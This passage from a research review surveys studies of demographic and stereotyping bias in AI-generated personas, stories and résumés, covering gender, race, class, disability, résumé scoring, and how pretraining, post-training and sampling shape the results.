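| Women | slightly positive | −6.1 | −7.6 to +10.7 |

All figures are in percentage points. Those for the median occupation come from the robust regression, which gives less weight to unusual occupations. The average gives every occupation equal weight, so a few very large gaps can dominate it.

Suppose a model makes 95% of workers Asian in eight occupations where the real share is 12%, and 1% in the other 33, where the real share is 5%. The average gap is +13 points, even though the model generates too few Asian workers in four-fifths of the occupations. Something similar seems to have happened in the audit. The average gap for Asian workers is +12 points, but three of the four models generated too few of them in the median occupation. (For Mistral and DeepSeek, the ordinary regression reverses the sign.)

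For women, the two estimates point in opposite directions, probably because of the reversals. Gemini's engineers and software developers each contribute a gap of more than 60 points to the average but have little effect on the robust regression. In the ordinary regressions, women are above their real share in the median occupation for all four models, but the margins of error include zero or come very close to it. The pooled figure of −6.1 is therefore weak evidence that women are underrepresented.

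Other research also suggests that models generate too many women. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues found more women than men across occupations in generated personas and biographies. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that, in all but the most male-dominated jobs, a model assumed the worker was a woman more often than women's share of the workforce would suggest. This tendency grew after each stage of post-training.

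### How exaggeration and reversals fit together

Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate gender stereotypes. This is an overall trend across the 41 occupations, and it allows for exceptions such as mostly female engineers. In 137 of the 164 combinations, the model kept the real majority gender, usually at close to 100%, which is enough to make the fitted curve steep.

A steep curve can also produce reversals by itself. According to the published coefficients, the curves for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek reach 50% women among generated personas when women make up about 37% of the real workforce. Occupations that are between 37% and 50% women should therefore become majority female in the generated personas. For doctors, GPT-4's curve predicts about 80% women.

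The curves do not explain the results for chefs and engineers. GPT-4's curve predicts that 11% of chefs will be women, and Gemini's predicts 9% for engineers, but the profiles the models generated are far from those figures. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they tried to increase diversity.

### What a single prompt can show

All these figures come from one prompt at default settings. Keeping the prompt fixed allows fair comparisons between occupations and models, and shows what a developer using a similar prompt would have got. But it can't show how much of the bias comes from the models rather than the wording. Van der Linden and colleagues concede that all four models may react to this prompt in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove a common source in the training data.

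The audit also used prompts for one person at a time, and requesting 100 nurses at once might produce more men. The audit therefore measures how well these models generate populations when a developer requests people individually, which is a common way to use them but not the only one.

### Personas built from personality tests

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) found a very different racial mix in *The Personality Trap*, where they gave five models only a person's answers to a personality questionnaire, with no occupation. The models had to write a matching biography and fill in the person's age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions and four scales: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism and a "lie" scale for answers too virtuous to be believable. Each model wrote ten populations of 826 personas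 from the same 826 sets of answers.

The team then altered the answers so that every persona had the highest possible psychoticism score, and each model wrote five more populations. The table shows average percentages:

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Non-binary at maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 45 | 29 | 99 | 89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 9 | 0.1 | 89 | 0.3 |
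| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 9 | 3 | 62 | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 78 | 0.02 | 99 | 0.4 |

All five models received the same answers, so the difference between 91% women and 100% men comes from the models, not the personalities. The personas' politics also varied by model. Conservatives made up 33% of the smaller Llama model's personas and 43% of the larger one's, but less than 1% of the others'. The average age was between 28 and 32, most personas lived in large American cities, and none was Muslim or Jewish.

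GPT-4o's personas were 99% white, whereas in the occupational audit GPT-4 underrepresented white workers by about 24 percentage points in the median occupation. These are different models, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that models generally generate too few white people. Both studies found too few Black people. In *The Personality Trap*, they made up at most 1% of any model's personas, and three of the five models generated none.

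Psychologists associate psychoticism with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links it to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models treat these identities as a kind of pathology. Maximising psychoticism had a very large effect in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost none in the other three models. Maximising neuroticism had a smaller effect. GPT-4o's non-binary share rose to 40%, while 98% of Claude's personas were women.

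The two models may associate non-binary people with unconventional lives rather than with aggression, which would still be a stereotype but a less damaging one. The models received the answers but not the name of the trait, and the psychoticism questions are largely about convention. Someone with the maximum score thinks that marriage is old-fashioned, isn't worried by debt, would try dangerous drugs and prefers their own way to society's rules.

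The questionnaire answers came from an earlier study in which GPT-4o simulated a group of Spanish students, and they don't resemble real people's answers. The simulated students averaged 5.89 out of 6 on the lie scale, so nearly all of them denied ever having cheated at a game, blamed someone else or taken anything, even a pin, that wasn't theirs. The experiment shows that models infer demographics from personality in stereotyped ways, but the percentages could be quite different with answers from real people, and Amidei and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment that way.

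### Social class

In the occupational audit, the models inflated pay for the top jobs. The median salary of a generated chief executive was 132% above the official figure in GPT-4's profiles and 1,425% above it in Gemini's. The audit can't show which classes a model generates most often, because the prompt supplies the job.

When models choose the job themselves, they seem to favour professionals. The most direct evidence is a study called *When AI Imagines the User*, as summarised under the same title by the consultancy OwnYourAI. Only 7.6% of the study's 327 user personas, generated by ChatGPT 5.1 and the design tools Figma AI and Visily, were working class. The share was 14% for ChatGPT, 9.5% for Figma AI and zero for Visily, against a benchmark of 20 to 25%. These figures call for caution because the summary doesn't explain the benchmark or define "working class", and 7.6% of 327 is only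 25 personas. The personas also represent users of digital products, whose jobs may differ from those of the general population.

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found a similar pattern in characters that models invented for simulated societies. It sorted their jobs into the nine main groups of ISCO-08, an international job classification, and compared the results with estimates of global employment. Models generated too many higher-status or aspirational jobs, such as software engineer, product manager and schoolteacher, which are also mentioned often in books and other texts. Clerical work (group 4) made up 15.4% of the roles from Meta's Llama 3.3, compared with 4.9% of jobs worldwide. The global comparison probably overstates the bias, since a model writing in English may be describing a rich country, where fewer people farm or do manual work.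 But the personas in *The Personality Trap* show a similar bias. They typically worked in finance, technology, design, research or health, even though the questionnaire has no questions about education or work.

When asked directly for a person's class, models give answers that suggest a lower status than the occupations they assign. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly answered "middle class" or "lower class". GPT-4o mini described 71% of men as middle class, 29% as lower class and none as upper class. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence from occupations, because a model can call someone middle class and also make them a software engineer. The answers also varied by race. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 12% of Black people, 4% of white people and nobody from the other groups as lower class.

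Cao and colleagues also found that models link class with identity. On their scale, where anything above 0.66 counts as high, the average association with class across 12 models was 0.96 for names, 0.66 for ethnicity and 0.48 for gender. Most models put heterosexual men in the upper class more often than heterosexual women. Because these scores don't measure how many personas are in each class, they can't confirm a shortage of working-class personas. Overall, the evidence makes such a shortage likely when models choose people's jobs, but gives no reliable estimate of its size.

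### Models released in 2026

Most of these findings rest on older models. Van der Linden and colleagues audited models from 2023 to 2025, Amidei and colleagues used versions from 2024, and the class studies include nothing newer than ChatGPT 5.1. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models (GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Max) and the older Llama 4 Maverick. They collected 51,840 texts about people in six roles and 12 geographic settings.

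The models still tended to put women in prestigious jobs. When each model was asked 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States, 77% to 100% of the executives were women, depending on the model, compared with 33% in reality. Thirty texts per model is a small sample, but even the lowest result is too far above 50% to be due to chance.

For race, religion and sexual orientation, Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between the generated people and the population of each place on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The averages ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Max, while chance would account for no more than about 0.03. A model that gave every persona the same religion, one held by a quarter of the population, would score 0.55. The prompts required the model to state each attribute, and a separate check found that removing this requirement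 changed the mix. The distances also don't show which groups are missing, so it is unclear whether newer models still generate almost no Black workers or make almost all housekeepers Hispanic.

Zheng and colleagues chose the general population rather than the workforce as their main standard. They argue that a prompt for an imaginary chief executive isn't a request for a sample of actual ones, so matching the workforce needs a specific justification, such as simulating the labour market. The generated chief executives are 27 to 50 points too female by the population standard and 44 to 67 by the workforce standard, so the choice changes the size of this bias but not its direction. The choice matters more elsewhere, since replacing the population standard with an equal split between categories changed individual scores by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, raising some and lowering others.

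Much of this bias disappears if the language model doesn't choose the demographics. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, checked the million records in the Korean edition of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, which bases its demographics on official data. The share of any group defined by sex, age band and province was within 1.81 percentage points of the population register for April 2026, and within 0.56 points of the 2024 census figures for Korean nationals. But the dataset's designers treated some attributes as independent of each other because they lacked public data, and an earlier audit cited by Song and Hong found that the combinations of those attributes did not match the real population.

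## How models describe generated people and their careers

The descriptions in a set of personas can stereotype people even if each group's share of the set matches its share of the population. For example, biographies of female electricians might dwell on overcoming barriers, while those of male electricians describe the equipment they install.

Most studies of this problem fix the demographics in advance. Researchers request the same number of texts for each group, or supply the names themselves, so differences between the groups must come from what the model writes.

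### Early findings on race and gender

Cheng and colleagues found in 2023 that the marked words for people who were not white or not male tended to present them as different or exotic. Some tropes appeared only when the researchers looked at race and gender together, including tropicalism, which casts Latin Americans as colourful and sensual, and the sexualised description of minority women.

Models can also portray members of a group as too similar to each other. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) compared texts that ChatGPT wrote about Americans of different races and genders. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than those about White Americans. Texts about women were also more alike than those about men, but this difference was small and consistent only among African and Hispanic Americans.

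### Real people and their generated counterparts

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models write about heritage more often than real people do by matching each generated persona to an actual person. The researchers recruited 141 people online and asked them six open questions, including how they would describe themselves, what an average day was like and what they valued. They excluded 15 participants whose answers were flagged by an AI detector, which left 126. Each of five racial groups had between 21 and 28 people, and the other six people were multiracial or had another identity.

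GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. The prompts came in four versions. The shortest gave only the person's race, the next two added age and then gender, and the fullest also gave occupation, nationality and relationship status. The combination of 126 people, three models and four prompt versions produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

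One participant was a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects. She wrote about raising five children alone, volunteering as a patient advocate and spending too much time in doctors' offices because of a damaged immune system. Given only her race, GPT-4o wrote about a grandmother's stories, gospel music, social justice and natural hair care. Given her full profile, it mentioned her engineering career but made resilience her defining trait and described her as often the only woman and person of colour in the room.

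The same contrast appears in the words that set each group apart. This is a selection from the paper's lists:

| Group | Marked words in generated personas | Marked words in real people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, justice, jazz | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, traditions, elders, wisdom | business, learn, festival, morals |
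| Asian | immigrant, heritage, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | technical, science, god, design |
| White | Midwest, hiking, honesty, town | home, southern, son, children |

Real people's answers also contained some words that fit a stereotype, such as "math" and "anime" among Asian participants. But the most characteristic words in their answers overall were ordinary, such as "work", "people" and "like", and were much the same for every group. The generated White personas were also formulaic, with small towns and hiking, but they emphasized race less.

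### Four kinds of harm

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this pattern "algorithmic othering". The models make minority identities highly visible but portray the people themselves less authentically. The version published in 2026 lists four resulting harms: stereotyping, exoticism, erasure and benevolent bias.

Stereotyping means relying on stock ideas about a group. One example is the generated Black woman who mentions gospel music, tough love, activism and hair care. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* notes that a real person might mention one or two of these topics but generally wouldn't mention them all. The stereotype therefore lies in the combination and in how often it recurs.

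Exoticism means presenting people as foreign or picturesque to make the text more interesting. The models gave Hispanic personas an "abuela" (grandmother) and Asian personas kimchi, and "vibrant" was among the most characteristic words in personas from several minority groups.

Erasure leaves out the differences between individuals. To measure it, the team calculated how far apart the texts within each group were in meaning. With race-only prompts, the score was 1.68 for White personas, 1.39 for Black, 1.19 for Hispanic, 1.11 for Asian and 1.10 for American Indian or Alaska Native ones. Real people scored between 1.86 and 1.97 in every group. (The scores are probably on a doubled scale, because the published formula averages one minus the cosine similarity, which can't go far above 1. This doesn't affect comparisons between groups.)

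Some of the gap between models and people is expected, because a race-only prompt is identical for everyone in a group, while the real participants differed in age, job and family. But the White personas came from the same kind of prompt and still varied much more than the others. The paper also reports higher "novelty" for minority personas. This score measures how far a group's internal variety is from the average for all the texts, so a group with very repetitive texts gets a high score. The higher novelty is therefore not separate evidence that the minority personas' stories were unusual.

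Benevolent bias is stereotyping expressed as praise. On VADER's sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the generated Hispanic personas averaged 0.94 and the real Hispanic participants averaged 0.74. For White people, the figures were 0.91 and 0.81. A second sentiment classifier also found that the models inflated positivity more for Hispanic and Black people than for White people. Neither classifier found greater inflation for Asian people than for White people, so the pattern doesn't extend to all minority groups.

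The comparison with real people has two weaknesses. Participants had at most 30 minutes for all six questions and could not paste text, which probably made their writing plainer than the models'. More importantly, every prompt to the models stated the person's race, whereas the questions to participants didn't mention race. When a prompt gives only someone's race, the model has little else to write about. The full-profile prompts are the fairer test, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that the models kept returning to race even then. Comparisons between groups are sounder than comparisons between models and people, since the models received the same kinds of prompts for every group.

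### Personas of people with Down syndrome

Tone can convey a stereotype even when the facts are right. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied Persona-L, a web tool in which designers create a persona with Down syndrome and chat with it. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, finding relevant passages in a collection of real accounts and adding them to the model's prompt. Ten family caregivers and professionals, including speech therapists, each created three personas, one each for family life, education and employment, then talked with one of them at length and discussed it in an interview.

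Most participants thought the content was largely accurate. The personas mentioned visual schedules, checklists and social skills groups, all of which participants recognised from daily life. But the constant cheerfulness bothered them. "Everything has an exclamation point," one said. The personas rarely seemed frustrated, sad or bored, which reproduced the common belief that people with Down syndrome are always happy. Participants objected to this as much as to negative stereotypes, because it denies people a normal range of emotions.

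The language was also far too polished. Answers were long and followed a formula of a statement, a reason and a question back to the user. One participant said that a persona meant to be a child sounded like someone applying for a job. She put its speech at least three standard deviations above a realistic level, partly because many people with Down syndrome lack the breath control for such long sentences. Despite its fluency, the persona was too simple emotionally.

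Some problems came from the menus, not the model. The highest age option was 40 because the underlying accounts covered people from 10 to 40, but several participants thought this implied that people with Down syndrome die young. They also disagreed with some of the occupations. One thought a customer service job was realistic only for someone with unusually high abilities, and another said that most of the young people she knew went into day programmes after school. A menu that followed this advice could discourage ambition. None of the ten participants took part as a person with Down syndrome, so the study can't show how the people portrayed would judge the personas.

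Wu and colleagues also built a detector that checks each sentence for stereotypes about gender, professions and Down syndrome. It was 82% accurate overall. On Down syndrome stereotypes, it scored 99% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but this score means little because it comes from 34 test sentences that closely resembled the training data. GPT-4 had generated nearly all the examples in that category from just 30 originals. Checking one sentence at a time is also poorly suited to detecting constant cheerfulness, since each cheerful sentence is harmless by itself.

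### Who gets which role in a story

A story can stereotype someone through their role as well as through adjectives. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The 100 prompts never mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. They described 50 everyday situations involving study, work or personal relationships, each in two versions. The neutral version had a single character or characters who were equals, while the other gave one character more power, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". Each model wrote 1,000 stories per prompt between August and November 2023.

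The team inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names. They divided each name among races in proportion to the races of people with that name among 27 million Florida voters, so Maria counted as 72.3% Latino. They used names from Wikipedia for two groups missing from the voter data, Middle Eastern or North African people and Pacific Islanders.

Two ratios summarise the results. The first compares a group's share of the characters in the neutral stories with its share of the US population:

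representation ratio = share of characters / share of population

The second compares the two roles in the stories about unequal characters:

subordination ratio = share of subordinate characters / share of dominant characters

A group that supplied 10% of the struggling students and 2% of the star students would have a subordination ratio of 5.

In the neutral stories, 71% to 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and type of situation. Their median representation ratio was 1.25 in stories about study and 1.34 in stories about work. The medians for other racial groups ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern or North African characters to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders, both in stories about work. Non-binary characters appeared at about a tenth of their share of the population. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories were about couples other than a man and a woman.

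These figures seem to contradict the occupational audit by van der Linden and colleagues, in which models generated far too few White workers. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, because the audit required the model to state each person's ethnicity, while the stories left it to be inferred from a name. A model may therefore generate a diverse population when the prompt asks for ethnicity and a mostly White one when it doesn't. The two studies also used mostly different models.

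Minority characters became much more common once the story needed someone in a weaker position. The table shows how often selected names appeared in the stories about study. Each column covers 75,000 stories from the five models together:

| Name | Student in a neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
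| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 |

About 18% of the struggling students were named Maria, compared with 0.5% of the star students. If an auditor counted the characters in these stories without noting their roles, Latina girls would seem well represented.

Shieh and colleagues calculated separate subordination ratios for men and women in four minority groups, for each model and each type of situation. The group was more likely to be subordinate than dominant in 104 of the 120 cases, compared with one of 30 cases for White characters. White women were especially likely to be star students, with a median ratio of 0.25, and White men tended to hold the dominant role at work, with a ratio of 0.69.

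Some of the ratios are very large, such as the ratio of about 1,300 for Latino boys in Claude's school stories. In a 2025 summary of the work, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude named the struggling student Juan 1,380 times and the star student Juan once. With a denominator this small, a few more stories could halve the ratio, so its exact value means little, but the direction is clear from the raw counts.

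The plots also contain stereotypes. In one of Claude's stories, John tutors Maria in Spanish, even though she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her first language. ChatGPT 4 wrote about Ahmed, a bad-tempered engineering student from Cairo who struggles with English until an American classmate helps him. PaLM 2 wrote about Priya, a grateful new employee from India who has to adjust to American working life. Shieh and colleagues describe these as versions of the "perpetual foreigner", a stereotype in which people from certain groups are never seen as fully American.

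The prompts may have encouraged this, because they described the star student, doctor or software developer as American but didn't say the same of the person receiving help. A model could reasonably take the contrast as a hint that the second person came from abroad and choose a name to match. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jamal is a common name among Black Americans, yet it was given to the subordinate character in 154 of the stories about work and to the dominant character in only one. Prompts that called both characters American, or neither, would show how much the wording matters.

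Similar patterns appear outside American racial categories. *Who is feared and who is protected?*, an audit of how a model portrays migrants, cites one study in which people from the Global South had subordinate roles in generated texts, and another that found that characters from some demographic groups were more likely than others to become criminals.

### Résumés and reference letters

Differences between generated people are easier to measure in résumés than in stories, because résumés contain dates, job titles and employers. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a name, said that the person was applying for a position in the United States, and asked for a résumé with up to three jobs. They used 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and generated ten résumés per name. From a validated list, they chose names that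 suggested a similar social class and that people were unlikely to associate with immigrants.

Researchers then coded the 320 résumés by hand. Women's résumés had about 16 months less work experience than men's (p = 0.022), except among Asian names. Asian applicants' résumés had about 18 months less than White applicants' (p = 0.014). The coders also rated each job's seniority from 0 (no degree needed) to 3 (a senior position). Women's jobs scored about half a point lower, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.071). The team found no sign that the model gave women more career breaks the length of a maternity leave.

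The résumés differed most clearly in their signs of immigration. Spanish appeared on 65% of the résumés for Hispanic names, and 45% of those for Asian names mentioned languages. Fifteen of the 80 Asian résumés included education and work in Asia, and three Hispanic résumés included both in Mexico. No résumé for a Black or White name listed anything abroad. One Hispanic woman's résumé had an extra section stating that she held a green card, which the prompt had not asked for.

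In the résumés, most engineering and computing jobs also went to men, especially Asian men, and most administrative, retail and business jobs went to women. None of the engineering jobs went to someone with a Black name, but this could be due to chance, since there were only 23 such jobs and one résumé could list up to three of them.

The applicants were similar in other ways. All had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 94% of the résumés included an internship, and nobody had graduated before 2010. None of the résumés included health care, manufacturing or transport. Even a fair set of these résumés would represent only young graduates in office jobs and shops.

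Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) ran a much larger experiment, published in *Nature* as *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Of these, 34,560 were for 32 names, half female and half male, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested. Every name had 20 résumés in every occupation, so each occupation had equal numbers of women and men.

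The women in the résumés were still 1.6 years younger than the men on average, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. The women were also younger, and the men older, than applicants in résumés for the same jobs without a name. The age gap remained when GPT-4o mini picked the name and gender itself, with men 1.3 years older than women in the same occupation.

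The résumés match online media, where the same study found that women looked younger than men, or actually were younger, across nearly 1.4 million images and videos. They don't simply reflect the US workforce, in which census data show no systematic age difference between women and men.

Bias can also appear in generated reference letters, which present a second person's judgement of the applicant. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, which found gender bias in letters written by language models. The letters tended to praise women for their warmth and men for their leadership. Both are compliments, so a sentiment score could miss the difference, but an employer filling a management post might notice it.

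### Writing a résumé and scoring one

A model chooses the facts of a person's career when it writes a résumé, but only judges existing facts when it scores one. Bias in writing résumés affects synthetic personas and any model trained on them, while bias in scoring affects applicants directly. A model can be biased in one task and not the other.

Armstrong and colleagues tested résumé scoring separately from résumé generation. For the scoring experiment, they took ten human-written sample résumés, one per occupation, and changed only the name. GPT-3.5 produced 48,000 scores from 1 to 100 under three prompts, which asked for an overall rating, the chance of an interview or the chance of being hired. The differences were tiny. Under the rating prompt, White names scored 1.1 points higher than Asian names, 0.9 higher than Black names and 0.8 higher than Hispanic names. Under the interview prompt,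 women scored 0.3 points lower than men, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model showed much more bias when it could invent the applicant's career than when it scored a fixed résumé.

Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the résumés it had written. Scores rose by about 0.04 points per year of the applicant's age, after controlling for name and occupation. The increase per year was 0.04 points greater for men than for women. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

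This design is closer to a chain of AI systems in which one writes and another evaluates, but it makes the cause of the scores harder to identify. An older applicant's résumé generally contains more experience, and rewarding experience isn't necessarily age discrimination. The résumés for older men may also have described more impressive jobs than those for older women. Armstrong and colleagues' method rules out such explanations because it changes only the name.

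Newer models often favour women when they score résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 models answered yes for male and female applicants. Only GPT-3.5 significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points, and it was also the only model that favoured White applicants. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 2.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear preference. In an experiment described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, five models from several companies evaluated about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications. The models favoured women overall but disadvantaged Black men.

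The scoring results for GPT-3.5 are therefore a poor guide to current models. The biases in writing may not have reversed as the scoring biases did, because a model could give women higher scores and still make them younger and less experienced when it invents them. The writing experiments described here all used models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of those gaps in the newest models is uncertain.

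### One worker, from name to score

A hypothetical example shows how these differences could combine. Suppose a user asks for the résumés of two accountants, Mario Torres and Maria Torres, in requests that are identical except for the first name. Mario is 40 and has 15 years of relevant experience. If the gaps equal the averages for GPT-4o mini, Maria is 38.4 and has 14.1 years. Her current job might also be slightly more junior, if the weak evidence from GPT-3.5 is right, and both résumés might list Spanish because of the surname. A reference letter might describe Maria as warm and Mario as a role model.

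Adding these gaps together would be wrong because they come from different models and some overlap. Maria, for example, has less experience partly because she is younger. No study has followed the same persona through every step.

At the end of the chain, being 1.6 years younger lowers Maria's score by only 0.06 points out of 100, at 0.04 points per year. The extra reward for older men has a larger effect over a career, because a man's score rises 0.8 points more than a woman's between the ages of 30 and 50. Even that difference would rarely decide who gets an interview unless the scores were very close.

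Cut-offs have a much larger effect. Suppose a set of résumés has equal numbers of men and women, with experience averaging 10 years for men and 9.1 for women, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 years. If a developer creates personas of senior staff from everyone with at least 15 years, 10.6% of the men qualify but only 7.0% of the women. The senior personas would include about three men for every two women.

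## How training, prompts and sampling shape the personas

Skew in a persona can come from the model's initial training text, its later training, the sampling settings or the prompt. Researchers can't tell from a finished persona which of these caused the skew. They would have to change one and hold the rest fixed, which outsiders can rarely do with commercial models because they usually have access only to the final version.

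### Associations from pretraining

The standard explanation for stereotyped personas is that models learn associations between groups, jobs and traits from web text. One way to test this is to compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the finished model built from it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

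The researchers gave each model a short statement about a persona, a situation and two possible answers. They then changed one attribute of the persona, such as gender or risk tolerance, and measured how much the log-odds between the two answers shifted. They repeated this for 57 attributes.

The base models already reacted to personas in much the same way as the finished ones. Multiplying all of a base model's shifts by a single number accounted for 64% to 79% of the finished model's shifts, measured by their squared size. The finished models' shifts were on average 0.76 to 4.96 times as strong as the base models', but generally went in the same direction. This suggests that much of the pattern comes from pretraining and that later training mostly strengthens or weakens it.

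In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three types of task. Preference training with DPO changed the effects more uniformly. In the three models where Zhou and colleagues could separate DPO from fine-tuning, a single multiplier accounted for 94% to 97% of DPO's shifts.

This is the closest available evidence on what pretraining contributes, but it comes from small models choosing between two answers, not writing personas. It also can't show which texts the models learned the associations from. Testing this would require pretraining a model again without some of the text, so the link between particular web pages and particular stereotypes remains an inference.

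### Post-training and personas that grow alike

Post-training could narrow a model's output, since it rewards good answers and a model can do well by giving the same good answer every time. It could also make output more varied if developers reward diversity. To test whether rewarding diversity explains why Gemini's engineers are mostly women, researchers would need a version of Gemini trained without those rewards. The study of occupational bias across the training lifecycle offers only indirect support, since it found that models cast more workers as women after each stage of post-training.

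Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, studied narrowing, which they call persona collapse. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had eight models play them. The models took a 44-question personality test, answered 131 moral questions, and wrote self-introductions. The team compared the personality test results with answers from 2,058 real Americans.

One of their measures, coverage, treats each set of answers as a point in space. It draws a neighbourhood around every real person, large enough to take in a fixed number of other real people, and reports the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one persona. Another measure is the number of answer options in effective use:

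E = 1 / Σp²

Here *p* is the share of personas choosing each option. On a five-point scale, E is 5 if the personas choose each option equally often and 1 if they all choose the same one.

Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly improved it, so a developer can't fix low coverage by generating more personas. Gender appeared in 89% of the self-introductions and country in 86%, but age appeared in only 30% and social class in 23%. A set of these personas would look varied by gender and nationality but reveal little about class, even though every profile included it.

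Two of the models came with earlier versions, which allowed the team to measure the effect of extra training in role-play:

| Model | Coverage | Options in effective use (personality) | Options in effective use (moral questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| After persona fine-tuning | 0.16 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| After persona fine-tuning | 0.56 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
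| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 3.58 | 3.21 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that persona fine-tuning makes the population less varied. Their personality results support this, with the fine-tuned Llama model giving the middle answer 83.7% of the time. But on the moral questions, the range of answers was wider after fine-tuning in both model families, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every task.

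Some of the clustering on the personality test may also come from the study's design. The profiles set each personality trait to low, neutral or high, whereas real people vary continuously. The models that followed these settings most closely separated the high and low groups by more than six standard deviations; psychologists call a gap of two "huge". Real people received no such instructions, so part of that contrast is probably artificial.

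The study also can't show how much collapse ordinary post-training causes, because all eight models had already been through it. Xiao and colleagues left out base models, arguing that they can't reliably play a persona from a prompt. Zhou and colleagues got around this by using worked examples and a choice of two answers, but that method can't measure how varied self-introductions are.

### Sampling settings

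A low temperature makes modal generation worse, as the nurse calculation showed, but a high temperature doesn't necessarily fix it. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, 2025) had models answer survey questions as members of different groups. They read the answer probabilities directly, so sampling could not affect the result. In 88% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B assigned more than 99.9% of the probability to a single option.

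If two answers have probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to about 97% and 3%. Real opinion is rarely that one-sided, and much higher temperatures make longer texts incoherent. In this model, then, most of the narrowness is already in the probabilities before sampling.

Temperature also can't reorder the options. If a model gives "female" a higher probability than "male" for engineers, "female" will remain the more likely choice at every temperature. Zhou and colleagues compared models with human survey answers and found that the finished models reacted more strongly to personas than the base models did, which sometimes made them less accurate. Adjusting the temperature removed most of that disadvantage, but the models still made errors about which groups were more likely to give which answer.

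The occupational audit and the persona collapse study both used default settings. Their results therefore reflect both the model's probabilities and the provider's sampling choices, and neither study can show how much each contributed.

### Letting the model write more of the persona

If a prompt specifies only an age and a state, the model has to supply the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They drew people's age, sex, race and state from US census data, keeping the real combinations, and then let models add more and more:

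- **Meta personas** contained only the census facts.
- **Objective tabular personas** added attributes such as income, education and occupation, which the model picked from census categories.
- **Subjective tabular personas** also included open-ended attributes such as political affiliation and leisure preferences.
- **Descriptive personas** were free narratives that a model wrote from the census facts.

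Six open models produced about a million personas, and the team sampled 1,000 people per state. A model then received each persona with a question and chose an answer on that person's behalf.

When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and simulated their votes in the 2024 presidential election, the meta personas came closest to the real result. The more of a persona the model had written, the further the vote moved towards the Democrats. With descriptive personas, the Democratic candidate won every state. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 also shifted towards the Democrats, even though the models' training data probably included the real results.

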